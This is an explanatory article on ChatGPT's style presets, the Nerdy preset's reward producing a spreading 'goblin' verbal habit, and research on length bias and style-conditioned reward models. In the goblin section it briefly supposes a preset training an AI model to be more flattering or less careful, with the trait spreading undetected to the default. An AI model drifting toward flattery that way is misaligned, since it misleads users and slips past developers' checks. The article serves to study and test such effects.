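OpenAI says that when a user lowers the warmth characteristic, ChatGPT should keep "the same response length and completeness" and only make the tone more neutral. The same rule applies to lowering enthusiasm, and a reply with fewer emojis should also stay complete. OpenAI gives no such rule for raising warmth or enthusiasm, or for changing the number of headers and lists.

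OpenAI illustrates each setting with a reply to a request for tips on preparing for a job interview. The replies for more and less warmth are both 26 words long. The warmer one opens with ten words of encouragement, which leaves room for three tips: have a few strong stories ready, practise aloud, and show curiosity about the team. The cooler one has room for five, including researching the company and confirming the logistics, which the warmer reply leaves out.

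These illustrations are short, and the rule is only that a cooler reply should be as complete as an ordinary one. But they show why warmth is hard to change on its own, since encouragement takes up words and a warmer reply must either be longer or leave something out.

The presets differ more. OpenAI shows how each might answer "Do ants farm fungi?" The Efficient answer has 37 words and the Friendly one 77.

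| | Efficient | Friendly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | "Yes." | "Yeah." |
| Manner | Plain statements | Calls the ants "full-time fungus farmers" and ends with a joke about marriage |
| Facts in both | Ants take plant material underground, grow particular fungi on it and eat the result | The same |
| Facts in one only | The ants belong mainly to the tribe Attini; the fungus grows nutrient-rich structures for them to eat | Leafcutter ants in the Americas are a leading example; the farming is millions of years old; ants and fungus can't live without each other |

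The answers differ in tone in the first two rows and in content in the last, where each includes something the other leaves out. A biology student might want the name of the tribe, while a curious reader would probably get more from learning that the two species depend on each other. Someone who chose Friendly for its tone would not know that the choice also affected which facts appeared.

Some of the difference between the presets' answers may be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently under the same settings. Separating a preset's effect from this variation would take many answers per preset, but OpenAI publishes only one.

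The difference matters more when the user wants a judgement. Another of OpenAI's examples is "They read my message an hour ago. Am I overthinking this?" In the Friendly style, the assistant replies that the user probably is and suggests setting the thought aside. In the Efficient style, it replies that an hour's silence is not unusual and that nobody can conclude anything without more data. Both replies are reasonable, but only the Friendly one answers the question and offers advice.

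### Exemptions and conflicts

The presets don't fully apply to text that the user asks ChatGPT to produce, such as an email, a social media post, a résumé or code. The model should take the style of such text from the request and the context. If a user with the Friendly preset asks for Python code to calculate shipping costs, the code should be ordinary working code without chattiness. This makes sense because such text usually goes to somebody else or has to run on a computer, and a job application in the Cynical style could harm the applicant.

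ChatGPT's style presets exempt the work itself but still apply to its remarks about the work. When OpenAI asked for a simple maze game under the Cynical preset, ChatGPT introduced the code with a joke that the player would eventually wonder why they hadn't gone outside, while under the Efficient preset it gave no introduction. The presets don't reliably set the style of emails, so users who want a particular style have to ask for it.

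Saved memories can also weaken a preset. ChatGPT can store facts and preferences from earlier conversations and use them in later ones. OpenAI warns that a saved preference for serious, professional responses may override the preset or make its traits less visible. Instructions in the current chat can have the same effect.

A user may not know that ChatGPT has stored a memory that affects its style. Since June 2026, ChatGPT has updated memories automatically for a growing number of users, keeping the details it ranks as most important. Suppose somebody asks for a sober tone while writing to a bereaved colleague, and ChatGPT stores this as a general preference. The Quirky preset could then become less playful in every chat, and the style menu would not show why. Users can look for the cause under the Sources icon below a response, which lists the memories, past chats and custom instructions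 that helped personalise it. OpenAI cautions that the list may be incomplete.

OpenAI says that the base style, the characteristics and the custom instructions work together, but does not say which takes priority. It is therefore unclear what happens if a user chooses Professional as the base style, asks for more emojis in the characteristics and writes "never use emojis" in the custom instructions. The *Model Spec* suggests that the written instruction takes priority, because presets seem to act as defaults that a user's own words can override.

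OpenAI's pages are also inconsistent about when a change to custom instructions takes effect. In April 2026 OpenAI wrote that custom instructions apply to new conversations, but according to the release notes they have also applied to existing ones since November 2025. The release notes describe this update in detail, so they are more likely to be right. In temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history, custom instructions apply only if the user turns on personalisation at the start, an option OpenAI added in August 2026.

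### Other assistants

*Cómo cambiar la personalidad de tu IA* (2026), a guide from the Spanish newspaper El Plural, covers ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Grok, Meta AI and Perplexity. All eight let users adjust how they respond to some extent, but only some have permanent settings. Others work better with written instructions, projects (groups of chats that share instructions) or a carefully worded prompt.

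For users, the main difference between products is how often they have to repeat themselves. Someone who doesn't want lists might set that preference with one click in one product but have to keep asking for it in another.

Companies also use written instructions to set an assistant's default manner. In a passage of the Claude Opus 4.5 system prompt, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic tells Claude that when users are rude or insulting, it need not apologise and can insist on kindness and dignity. Anthropic added the same passage to the prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in November 2025.

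### Prompt text and training behind the presets

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes part of the system prompt for OpenAI's Nerdy preset. The prompt told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension through playful language. OpenAI had also trained the model to follow this prompt by rewarding responses that suited the personality.

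Prompt text also determines at least part of the default style. When OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026, it called the change a "Personality System Prompt Update".

OpenAI has revealed less about the other presets and the four characteristics. It has said that it trained the model for the personality feature in general, but not whether each preset had its own reward, and it hasn't published the current prompts on its help pages. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* describes the characteristics as a likely extension of custom instructions. OpenAI's descriptions of the levels support this because they read like instructions to a model. One, for example, is to use emojis sparingly in chatty replies and not at all in informational ones. A new preset also takes effect in an existing chat, which is easy to do if the software only has to replace text in the model's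 input. Neither detail rules out additional training.

The reward for Nerdy had a side effect on responses to people who had never chosen the preset. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI was not alarmed at first. Mentions of the creatures became even more frequent with GPT-5.4, and the company looked at where they occurred. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so on average a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

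The prompt included an instruction to use playful language but none to mention goblins, so OpenAI examined the training. It compared how the Nerdy reward had scored responses to the same task with and without the two words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward tended to be higher for responses with the words. The reward was meant to favour a playful style, but it unintentionally favoured this verbal habit too.

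OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as the goblins became more common during training with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. The same parameters produce the model's responses under every preset, so a habit that training strengthens in one can appear in the others. OpenAI describes how later training can then reinforce the habit:

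1. The reward favours playful responses, and some of these contain goblins.
2. The model mentions goblins more often in the responses it writes during training.
3. Developers use some of these responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. The model learns from the examples to mention goblins even more readily.

Goblin metaphors do little harm, and OpenAI found them easily because it could count a single word. If a preset made the model slightly more flattering or less careful, that trait could spread to the default in the same way and be much harder to detect. OpenAI's account gives developers a good reason to test the default as well as the new preset whenever they train one.

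OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy preset in March 2026 to simplify the options and improve response quality, according to its release notes. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and similar creatures, and filtered out training data that mentioned them. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy preset but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without the preset. GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI found that the model also habitually mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI added an instruction to the developer prompt to keep goblins out of the responses.

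## What raters and reward models judge once the style is given

OpenAI's reward for the Nerdy preset scored how well a response suited the personality in the prompt. Human raters can make the same kind of judgment. If a request comes with a style setting, such as "under 80 words, no lists", the company can ask raters whether each answer matches the setting and which answer is better for somebody who wants that style, instead of just asking which answer they prefer.

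A program can check much of whether an answer matches the requested style by counting words, bullet points and emojis, but a human or a language model has to judge warmth and humour. Setting the style also changes how raters compare quality. If both answers are about 75 words long, a rater who loves detail can't pick the longer one and has to choose for another reason.

### How differences in taste hide correctness

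In the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log-odds that a rater picks one over the other. As an invented example, suppose raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one, and correctness adds 1 to the log-odds for every rater. Length adds 2 for the half of raters who like long answers and subtracts 2 for the half who dislike them.

| Correct answer | Raters who like length | Raters who dislike length | All raters |
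| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer | 1 + 2 = 3, or 95% | 1 − 2 = −1, or 27% | 61% |
| Shorter | 1 − 2 = −1, or 27% | 1 + 2 = 3, or 95% | 61% |
| Same length | 1, or 73% | 1, or 73% | 73% |

Every rater values correctness equally in all three rows. The correct answer wins 73% of the votes when both answers have the requested length, but only 61% when the lengths differ, because most votes then depend on the raters' taste.

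A developer therefore needs far fewer ratings when the two answers are equal in length. If raters ignored correctness, they would choose the correct answer 50% of the time, so their preference for correct answers is measured by the margin above 50%. That margin is 11 points for pairs of unequal length and 23 for pairs of equal length. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed to tell it from chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a 5% significance test, the developer needs about 158 ratings of unequal pairs but only about 35 of equal ones.

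Collecting more ratings of unequal-length pairs reduces the noise but doesn't remove the distortion. Even with unlimited ratings, the reward model would learn a gap of ln(0.61/0.39), or about 0.45, although correctness is worth 1 to every rater. The distortion is greater when raters' tastes are unevenly split. If 70% of them like long answers, the correct answer wins only 47% of the comparisons in which it is shorter, so the reward model learns to score the incorrect answer higher. When the answers are equally long, the correct one still wins 73% of comparisons.

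Matching lengths helps more when raters have stronger preferences about style. If length moved the log-odds by 0.5 instead of 2, the correct answer would win 72% of the comparisons between answers of unequal length in the evenly split group, and matching would hardly be worth the effort.

### Matching the style within each pair

The simplest way to get the benefit is to have a model write both answers under the same style setting, discard any that don't follow it, and ask raters to compare the rest. The reward model doesn't need to change. The answers in Janus's preference pairs, by contrast, differed mainly in how well they followed the setting.

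However, matched pairs teach the reward model nothing about length. It may still score long answers higher because of its earlier training, and an assistant trained on those scores could exploit this. The developer therefore has to keep checking the setting separately during reinforcement learning.

A looser approach is to leave the lengths unequal but balance the data so that the longer answer loses about as often as it wins. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), balancing did not remove length bias. The reward models had low confidence on most training pairs, and where their confidence was high they tended to favor the longer answer, even when it was the wrong choice. The researchers suspect that the models rely too heavily on a small set of easy examples in which length predicts the choice.

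Answers that match in length and tone can still differ in style. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined whether reward models favour the recognisable style of particular language models, such as those in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Sensitivity to model style was associated with only about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, but with 4 to 16% for individual models. Users don't ask for a particular model's style, so no setting would control for it. A developer can reduce the problem by taking both answers in a pair from the same model.

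Matching also makes the reward model's task harder. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. Both texts in each pair were grammatical, factually accurate and similar in length, and people had marked the better one. Standard reward models agreed with the human choice only 52.7% of the time, which the researchers count as a drop of 42 percentage points. They conclude that such models mostly learn to detect errors. Because the pairs contained no factual errors, the result doesn't show how well matched pairs teach correctness. But it is a reason for caution in creative writing, where much of the quality lies in the style.

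### Telling the reward model which style the user wanted

A developer can also put the requested style in the reward model's input. The model can then give a short answer a high score under "brief" and a low one under "detailed". Pitis, Xiao and colleagues studied this approach with many kinds of context, including style, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024). They attribute part of the disagreement among raters to requests that leave out who is asking and why.

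They divide a reward model's error into two parts. Let Δ be the true reward gap between two answers and Δ̂ the model's estimate of it. If the real context is c and the model assumes ĉ, then

|Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even if given the correct context. The second is the error from using the wrong context. Suppose a user wants a short answer, and the true gap in favour of the short answer is 1. The model would estimate 0.8 if given this preference, but it infers that the user wants detail and estimates −1.5. The first term is 0.2 and the second is 2.3. An explicit style setting removes the part of the second term that comes from inferring the wrong style, because the setting supplies the style directly.

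This helps only if reward models use the context. To test whether they do, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 examples in pairs. Both examples in a pair had the same two answers, but their contexts called for opposite choices, so no model could do better than chance without the context. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one context called for nutritional facts and history, and the other for the economic impact on the food industry. Some contexts were one-sentence criteria, while others described a scenario from which the reader had to infer what mattered.

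The table gives the share of correct choices. The last column comes from the test set that Lee and colleagues made for Janus, with the system message as the context.

| Reward model | No context | Criterion | Scenario | Janus's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |
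| Mistral RM after training with contexts | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |

Existing reward models could already use a clear criterion, and training them with contexts improved them a good deal. The improvement on Janus's test is more convincing because that test's preferences came from a different research group. The near-perfect scores in the middle columns are on the same kind of data used in training, which the researchers had deliberately made easy to judge.

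The models didn't always follow the context. Pitis and colleagues took human choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models, and added an instruction that the answers should be nonsense and the ratings random. A model that followed this instruction would agree with the human choices about 50% of the time. UltraRM agreed 71.8% of the time, compared with 77.1% without the instruction. When the instruction was to reward bad answers, it still agreed 71.9% of the time. The model they had trained with contexts did better, agreeing 53.5% of the time with the first instruction and 51.8% with the second, but the second figure should have been far below 50%. If a reward model ignores a style setting in the same way, training will push responses back towards the pooled style, whatever style users chose.

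A standing preference can also serve as the context. The researchers invented five user profiles, had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each user would, and gave the profiles to the model they had trained. It predicted 80% of the choices, compared with 53% without a profile. When GPT-4 Turbo instead inferred the profile from 32 of a user's choices, the model predicted 76%. It was less accurate with profiles than with the one-sentence criteria, presumably because a general description of a user is less specific about any particular request.

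These tests measured how well a reward model predicts preferences, most of which were synthetic. Many of the contexts concerned content as well as style. Pitis and colleagues did not train an assistant with the context-aware rewards and measure its accuracy.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, come closer to a training test. Their version of the Bradley-Terry model conditions each comparison on attributes of the responses, to separate a preference for quality from a preference for length. They use it to train reward models and in a form of direct preference optimization. They report that it makes models less prone to length bias and better at following instructions about length. We would expect this if an explicit length request lets the model stop treating length as a sign of quality, but neither result measures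 factual accuracy.

Xie and colleagues note that standard RLHF data don't record which style the user wanted, and that data from users with varied preferences are hard to collect. Adding labels afterwards may not help much. When GPT-4 guessed a plausible context for each Chatbot Arena comparison, the accuracy of the model trained by Pitis and colleagues rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. It reached 90.9% when GPT-4 could see which answer the person had chosen, but a developer wouldn't have that information when predicting a new choice.

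Halpern and colleagues propose using ratings without such labels by training several reward functions together, so that the share of functions favouring an answer matches the share of raters who favoured it. Each function is then used to train a separate version of the assistant, and users can select one by stating a preference. The developer has to train and store several assistants, and can't choose in advance which differences in taste the functions will reflect.

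### Scoring style and substance separately

The remaining option is to collect separate scores, as HelpSteer did for correctness and verbosity. The developer can then reward correctness directly and reward style according to how closely it matches the setting. A program can score length, so raters don't have to judge it. If a user asks for 80 words, an answer of 85 might lose a little reward and an answer of 200 might lose a lot.

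*LexReward* (2026) scores answers to legal questions in Chinese separately on three dimensions, one of which is style. It trains a reward model for each dimension, using comparisons based on a written rubric for that dimension. It then merges the three models by combining the changes that training made to their parameters, so that only one model has to run. The separate models let a developer see which aspect of an answer improved during training. But style here is one of the qualities of a good legal answer, and users don't choose it.

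Even when raters answer separate questions about style and correctness, they may score a polished answer higher for correctness because it looks like the work of someone who knows the subject. Matched pairs protect against this better, since both answers should be about equally polished. But separate scores let the developer change the weight or target for style later without collecting new ratings of correctness.

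### Removing style statistically

A developer who only wants to keep length out of the reward doesn't need a user setting. *ODIN* (2024), by researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, describes a reward model with two outputs, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. During training, their sum has to predict which answer people chose. An additional term pushes the two scores apart:

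|correlation(r_Q, length)| − correlation(r_L, length)

Training minimizes this term, so r_L follows length closely and r_Q becomes independent of it. Another term keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. The developer then discards r_L and trains the assistant on r_Q alone.

The researchers tried this with about 22,000 comparisons from Open Assistant. In their test set, people had chosen the longer answer 66% of the time. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 with an ordinary reward model to 0.01 with ODIN (measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones). Overall accuracy in predicting human choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

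| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| People chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

ODIN is more even-handed, but it is still wrong more often than right when people preferred the shorter answer.

The researchers then trained 7-billion-parameter assistants with both reward models and compared versions whose answers had about the same average length. GPT-4 generally preferred the ODIN versions, and so did eight college students who judged answers to 60 prompts. On TruthfulQA, the ODIN versions scored 34.6 to 34.7%, the versions trained with the ordinary reward model 33.7 to 33.9%, and the starting model 32.7%. On three other tests of knowledge and reasoning, the differences were under one point and went in both directions. These results come closest to directly measuring how accuracy changes when length no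 longer affects the reward, and they suggest at most a small gain in truthfulness.

Other corrections come later in the process. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) adjusts the scores of a finished reward model, using only a batch of responses it has already scored. LMArena, the leaderboard that grew out of Chatbot Arena, ranks language models from people's votes between pairs of answers. Its style control adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula:

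log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (style of A − style of B)

The style term covers length and the use of headers, lists and bold text, each with its own weight γ. The leaderboard estimates these weights and the models' strengths together from the votes, then ranks the models by strength alone, so a model can't rise in the adjusted ranking just because voters tend to like long, heavily formatted answers.

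This kind of correction removes the average effect of style, whereas a style setting can deal with disagreement about it. In the worked example, the average effect of length is zero because half the raters like it and half dislike it. Statistical control would therefore change nothing, and the correct answer would still win 61% of comparisons. If 70% of raters like length, control does help. From the unequal pairs, it would estimate that the correct answer wins 62% of comparisons at equal length, so the reward model would no longer score the mistake higher. That is still well below the 73% that matched pairs would give, because the correction doesn't separate raters who like long answers from those who don't.

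Statistical control also requires deciding which features are part of style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several that a program can count, including characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. A program can't count condescension or dry humour as easily.

Even length isn't purely a matter of style. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues argue that whether an answer wins depends on its desirability, which includes correctness and consistency and is independent of length, and on how much information it contains, which is tied to length. A correction for length can therefore penalise an answer for being informative. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* reports that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate because they neglected legitimate preferences about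 length, so it adjusts the influence of length to each request. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges as a limitation that the ideal correlation between length and reward may not be zero, because people sometimes ask explicitly for a longer answer.

A length setting supplies the missing information about how long an answer the user wanted. The reward model can then penalise a 300-word answer when the user asked for 50 words, without discounting long answers when the user asked for detail. A developer could combine length settings with statistical control, using the latter for ratings collected without a setting and for stylistic habits that no setting covers.

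Either approach may do better than a simple penalty on length. The ODIN researchers found such a penalty less effective than their two-output model. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested a method closer to style settings, which preserves the features of human preferences during repeated rounds of training. This method shortened answers more than a length penalty did.

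### EVALUESTEER: reward models with a full user profile

Assistants often have much more information about a user than one style setting. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models can find the relevant part of a long profile and apply it.

They created 288 users by combining 18 sets of values with 16 sets of style preferences. The values came from real answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and each full value profile contained about 200 statements on subjects such as religion, immigration and crime. Each style profile had only four statements, which specified whether the user liked answers to be verbose or concise, difficult or easy to read, confident or tentative, and warm or cold.

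For each of 24 questions, such as "Should I believe in God?", GPT-4o wrote two replies that leaned towards opposite values, then rewrote them in contrasting styles. The verbose versions averaged 218 words and the concise ones 49. A reward model had to pick the reply a given user would prefer. In four of every six comparisons, the replies differed in values, and sometimes in style too. In the other two, they differed only in style. The researchers tested six reward models on 165,888 such comparisons, using 11 kinds of prompt.

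Four of the six were general language models acting as judges: GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The other two, both from the Skywork series, were language models trained specifically to score responses. The table gives accuracy with the full profile when the prompt specified whether to put values or style first. Some prompts also included an instruction for the judges to reason step by step before choosing.

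| Reward model | Values first | Style first | Values first, with reasoning | Style first, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 67% | 64% | 74% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 68% | 70% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 63% | 54% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62% | 62% | 64% | 61% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 56% | 59% | – | – |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 62% | 63% | – | – |

These figures are for replies that differed in verbosity. Accuracy was about 3 points lower for replies that differed in warmth. Each figure also combines comparisons that depended on values with comparisons that depended on style, so none measures only adherence to a style setting.

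Even the best result was below 75%, although accuracy exceeded 99% when the prompt contained only the relevant value and style statements. The 99% is partly due to the test's design, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly under that condition. Still, the same comparisons became much harder when the relevant statement was one of about 200. This is a reason for developers to use short, explicit settings. Giving a reward model "concise, warm" leaves less room for error than giving it everything the product has stored about the user.

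The researchers also ran the comparisons with no profile to find the models' own preferences. The models generally favoured verbose, cold and hard-to-read replies, though Gemini clearly preferred concise ones. The paper is inconsistent about confident wording. Its results report a preference for it only in GPT-4.1 Mini, but its discussion reports one in five of the six models. All six also leaned towards secular values. An assistant trained on such scores without a style setting would drift towards long, formal answers, whether or not its users wanted them.

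In another test, the models had the full profile but weren't told what to prioritize. They chose between a reply that fitted the user's values in the wrong style and one that fitted the style but not the values. They chose the matching style more often, by 33 percentage points on average and by 47 for Skywork-Qwen. A strong preference for style remained when the researchers cut the value profile to four statements, so the profile's much greater length doesn't fully explain the result.

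Ghate and colleagues call this a bias for style over substance. Substance here means agreement with the user's values, and a reply about religion can't be correct in the way a boiling time can. The result doesn't show that reward models would choose a wrong answer in the right style over a correct one in the wrong style, but it gives developers a reason to test for that before they add a style setting to the reward model's input. If every comparison has one answer that matches the setting and one that misses it, the match could dominate the score as length did before. In the worked example, if a match adds 2 to the log-odds for every rater, a correct answer that misses the setting wins only 27% of the time against a wrong one that matches it. Developers can avoid this by using pairs in which both answers match the setting.

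### The cost of learning quality at every setting

A reward model for one default style only has to learn what a good answer looks like in that style. If users can set the style, the model has to learn this for every setting, and the standard of quality differs between them. A good 30-word answer about vaccines picks the one or two facts that matter most, while a 300-word answer has room for exceptions and has to avoid padding. A model trained on ratings of 300-word answers learns little about which facts to keep in the short one.

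The number of possible style combinations grows quickly as dimensions are added. *RMGAP* (2026), a test of how well reward models handle different preferences, uses style profiles with five levels of formality, from casual to highly formal, and five of conciseness, from terse to verbose. These two dimensions alone make 25 combinations, and ChatGPT's menu has 567.

In the worked example, matching the lengths cut the number of ratings from 158 to 35. If nothing the reward model learned at one setting helped at another, the developer would need 35 ratings for each setting, and five settings would take more than the original 158. But much of the learning should carry over. A reward model that can recognise a wrong boiling time in a chatty reply should often recognise it in a terse one. Judgements about emphasis, completeness and humour probably transfer less well. Pitis and colleagues provide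 some evidence of transfer, since the model they trained with contexts also improved on Janus's unfamiliar preferences, but it still got about a fifth of those comparisons wrong.

Finding out whether the benefit outweighs the drawback would take an experiment that trains assistants and then measures their accuracy. None of the studies above, including those from 2026, isolates that effect. ODIN measured accuracy but gave users no setting, while the gains that Cai and colleagues report are in resisting length bias and controlling length. A fair test would start with several copies of one model and give each the same number of ratings. One copy would learn from ordinary pairs, a second from ordinary pairs with style removed statistically, and a third from pairs matched to a requested style. The researchers would then compare the copies' factual accuracy at several settings, including some missing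 from the ratings. Without the second copy, they couldn't tell whether any gain came from the settings or just from keeping length out of the reward.

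## How accurately models follow style settings

Suppose a user asks an assistant to repeat an explanation of vaccines in a more formal tone. The new version may be barely more formal, or far too formal. This is miscalibration, in which the output changes in the requested direction but by too little or too much. The new version may also be suitably formal but twice as long, which is a side effect because the user didn't ask for a different length. Even if the new version is right, the assistant may return to its usual chatty tone ten messages later, which is called fading.

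### Computing miscalibration and side effects

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, compute miscalibration and side effects from style scores. They score a text from 0 to 1 on each style dimension. Let r be the list of changes the user requested, one number per dimension, and o the list of changes the model made. The share of the requested change that the model delivered is

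s = (o · r) / |r|²

Here o · r means multiplying the two changes on each dimension and adding up the products, and |r| is the overall size of the change, the square root of the sum of its squares. Then

miscalibration = |1 − s|

orthogonality = |o − s r| / |o|

Orthogonality measures side effects. It is 0 if all the movement was in the requested direction and 1 if none was.

In this invented example, the user wants a text to be harder to read but no more formal:

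| | Reading difficulty | Formality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original text | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Requested | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Received | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The requested change is (0.4, 0) and the observed change is (0.3, 0.3), so s = 0.12/0.16 = 0.75. The model fell a quarter short of the requested change, so miscalibration is 0.25. The unrequested movement is 0.3 and the total movement is √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.42 = 0.71. Chang and colleagues also report the steering error, the straight-line distance between the requested and received scores, which is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32 here.

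A tester can measure fading by repeating the calculation for every reply in a conversation. Most published tests report a simpler measure, the share of replies that still follow the instruction at each turn.

### Rewriting texts to order

Chang and colleagues tested how well models rewrite existing texts, such as news articles, Reddit posts and passages from novels. They used four measures that a program can compute: reading difficulty (from sentence and word length), formality (from the mix of parts of speech), variety of vocabulary, and word count. A word-count score of 0 meant 78 words and a score of 1 meant 1,509.

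The main test had 64 texts with 32 requests each. Every request named three of the four dimensions, for example "make it longer, use less diverse language, and more formal", with "slightly" or "much" added for small or large changes. The models included GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, the Llama 3 family, Qwen3 and smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1.

Larger models were better calibrated. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 0.455 with 70 billion. But side effects hardly decreased with size, and even the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median orthogonality of 0.718. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random scores.

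The orthogonality of 0.718 reflects both side effects and requests for several changes that the model carried out unevenly, so it doesn't mean that every rewrite was as far off course as the invented one above. Suppose a user wants a text to be longer and more formal by 0.3 each, and the model only makes it longer. Orthogonality is again 0.71, even though the model changed nothing that the user wanted left alone.

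Requests that didn't mention formality give clearer evidence. When the researchers made such requests for harder text, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make the text more formal as well. Its steering error was also higher when reading difficulty and formality had to move in opposite directions (0.535) than when they had to move in the same direction (0.404). Difficult texts are often formal, so the model may have learned to change both together, much as SteerLM learned that replies with little humour contain no jokes.

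Chang and colleagues then tried three remedies on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1:

- **Better prompts.** Adding concrete editing instructions, and leaving out an order to change nothing else, lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Side effects stayed severe under every prompt they tried.
- **Repeated sampling.** The model wrote several versions and a program kept the one closest to the request. With four versions, the small model's steering error was 0.404, better than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one. But each further doubling lowered the error by 0.031 at most.
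- **Reinforcement learning.** The researchers trained the model with the steering error as a penalty, using only reading difficulty and formality and changing one at a time.

The table gives averages for this simpler task.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 versions | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
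| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training made the model much better at changing a text's style by the requested amount, but it didn't reduce side effects. The untrained model's low score on orthogonality, the measure of side effects, is partly an artefact. It returned 13% of the texts unchanged, which can't have side effects, and it stopped doing this after training. Penalising only side effects nearly eliminated them but made the model far worse at changing the style by the right amount, so a developer has to train for both.

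The trained model also handled requests for two changes at once, which it hadn't been trained on. Chang and colleagues point out that its side effects, measured by orthogonality, were about equal for usual and unusual combinations, but this was mostly because the score for usual combinations rose from 0.216 to 0.322. The score for unusual ones fell only slightly, from 0.330 to 0.317.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Repeated sampling and this kind of training also need a program to score the result, which is easy to write for word counts but hard to write for warmth.

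### Which styles respond to a push on the hidden state

Pushing a model's hidden state in a fixed direction works for some styles but not others. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on three small models with 150 concepts, 50 prompts and a range of strengths, generating 1.4 million responses. GPT-5-nano classified each response as missing the concept, expressing it coherently (a success), or incoherent. The table gives the share of successes when the researchers computed the direction from average differences, as Xu and Sheng did.

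| Model | Formatting and set phrases | Tone and ways of explaining | Personas, topics and overall form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 30% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 21% | 20% |

The rates are low partly because they include results from strengths that were much too weak or too strong. As the strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, and the best strength varied widely between concepts.

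Fan and colleagues mention that a consistently formal tone was easy in many cases, while exactly three bullet points seemed impossible. A likely reason is that a constant push can make bullet points more probable, but it stays the same however many have been written, so it can't end the list at three.

Written instructions work well for formatting. In August 2026, Jalal-Kamali gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20 prompts that requested a particular format (*From Behavior to Mechanism*, 2026). Every model used the format on at least 18 of them, and without the request, none used it on more than five. The test had few prompts and was only a check on the study's method, but it suggests that developers should use written instructions for formatting and reserve changes to a model's internals, if they use them at all, for tone.

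Fan and colleagues could often predict the outcome before the model finished its answer. They trained a classifier on how the push changed the hidden states over the first six tokens. More than three quarters of the useful information came from the first two tokens, and the direction of the change mattered more than its size.

The classifier scored about 0.8 out of 1 on concepts from its training and about 0.7 on 30 new ones, using a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. It was best at spotting answers that would break down. Its most common error was judging a strength too weak when it would have worked. When the classifier chose which strengths to try, it found a working one about 98% as often as trying them all, while the models wrote only 11% as much text. A product with a humour slider could use such a classifier to adjust the strength for each question, although the tests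 covered only models with up to 3 billion parameters.

### Length and other rules a program can check

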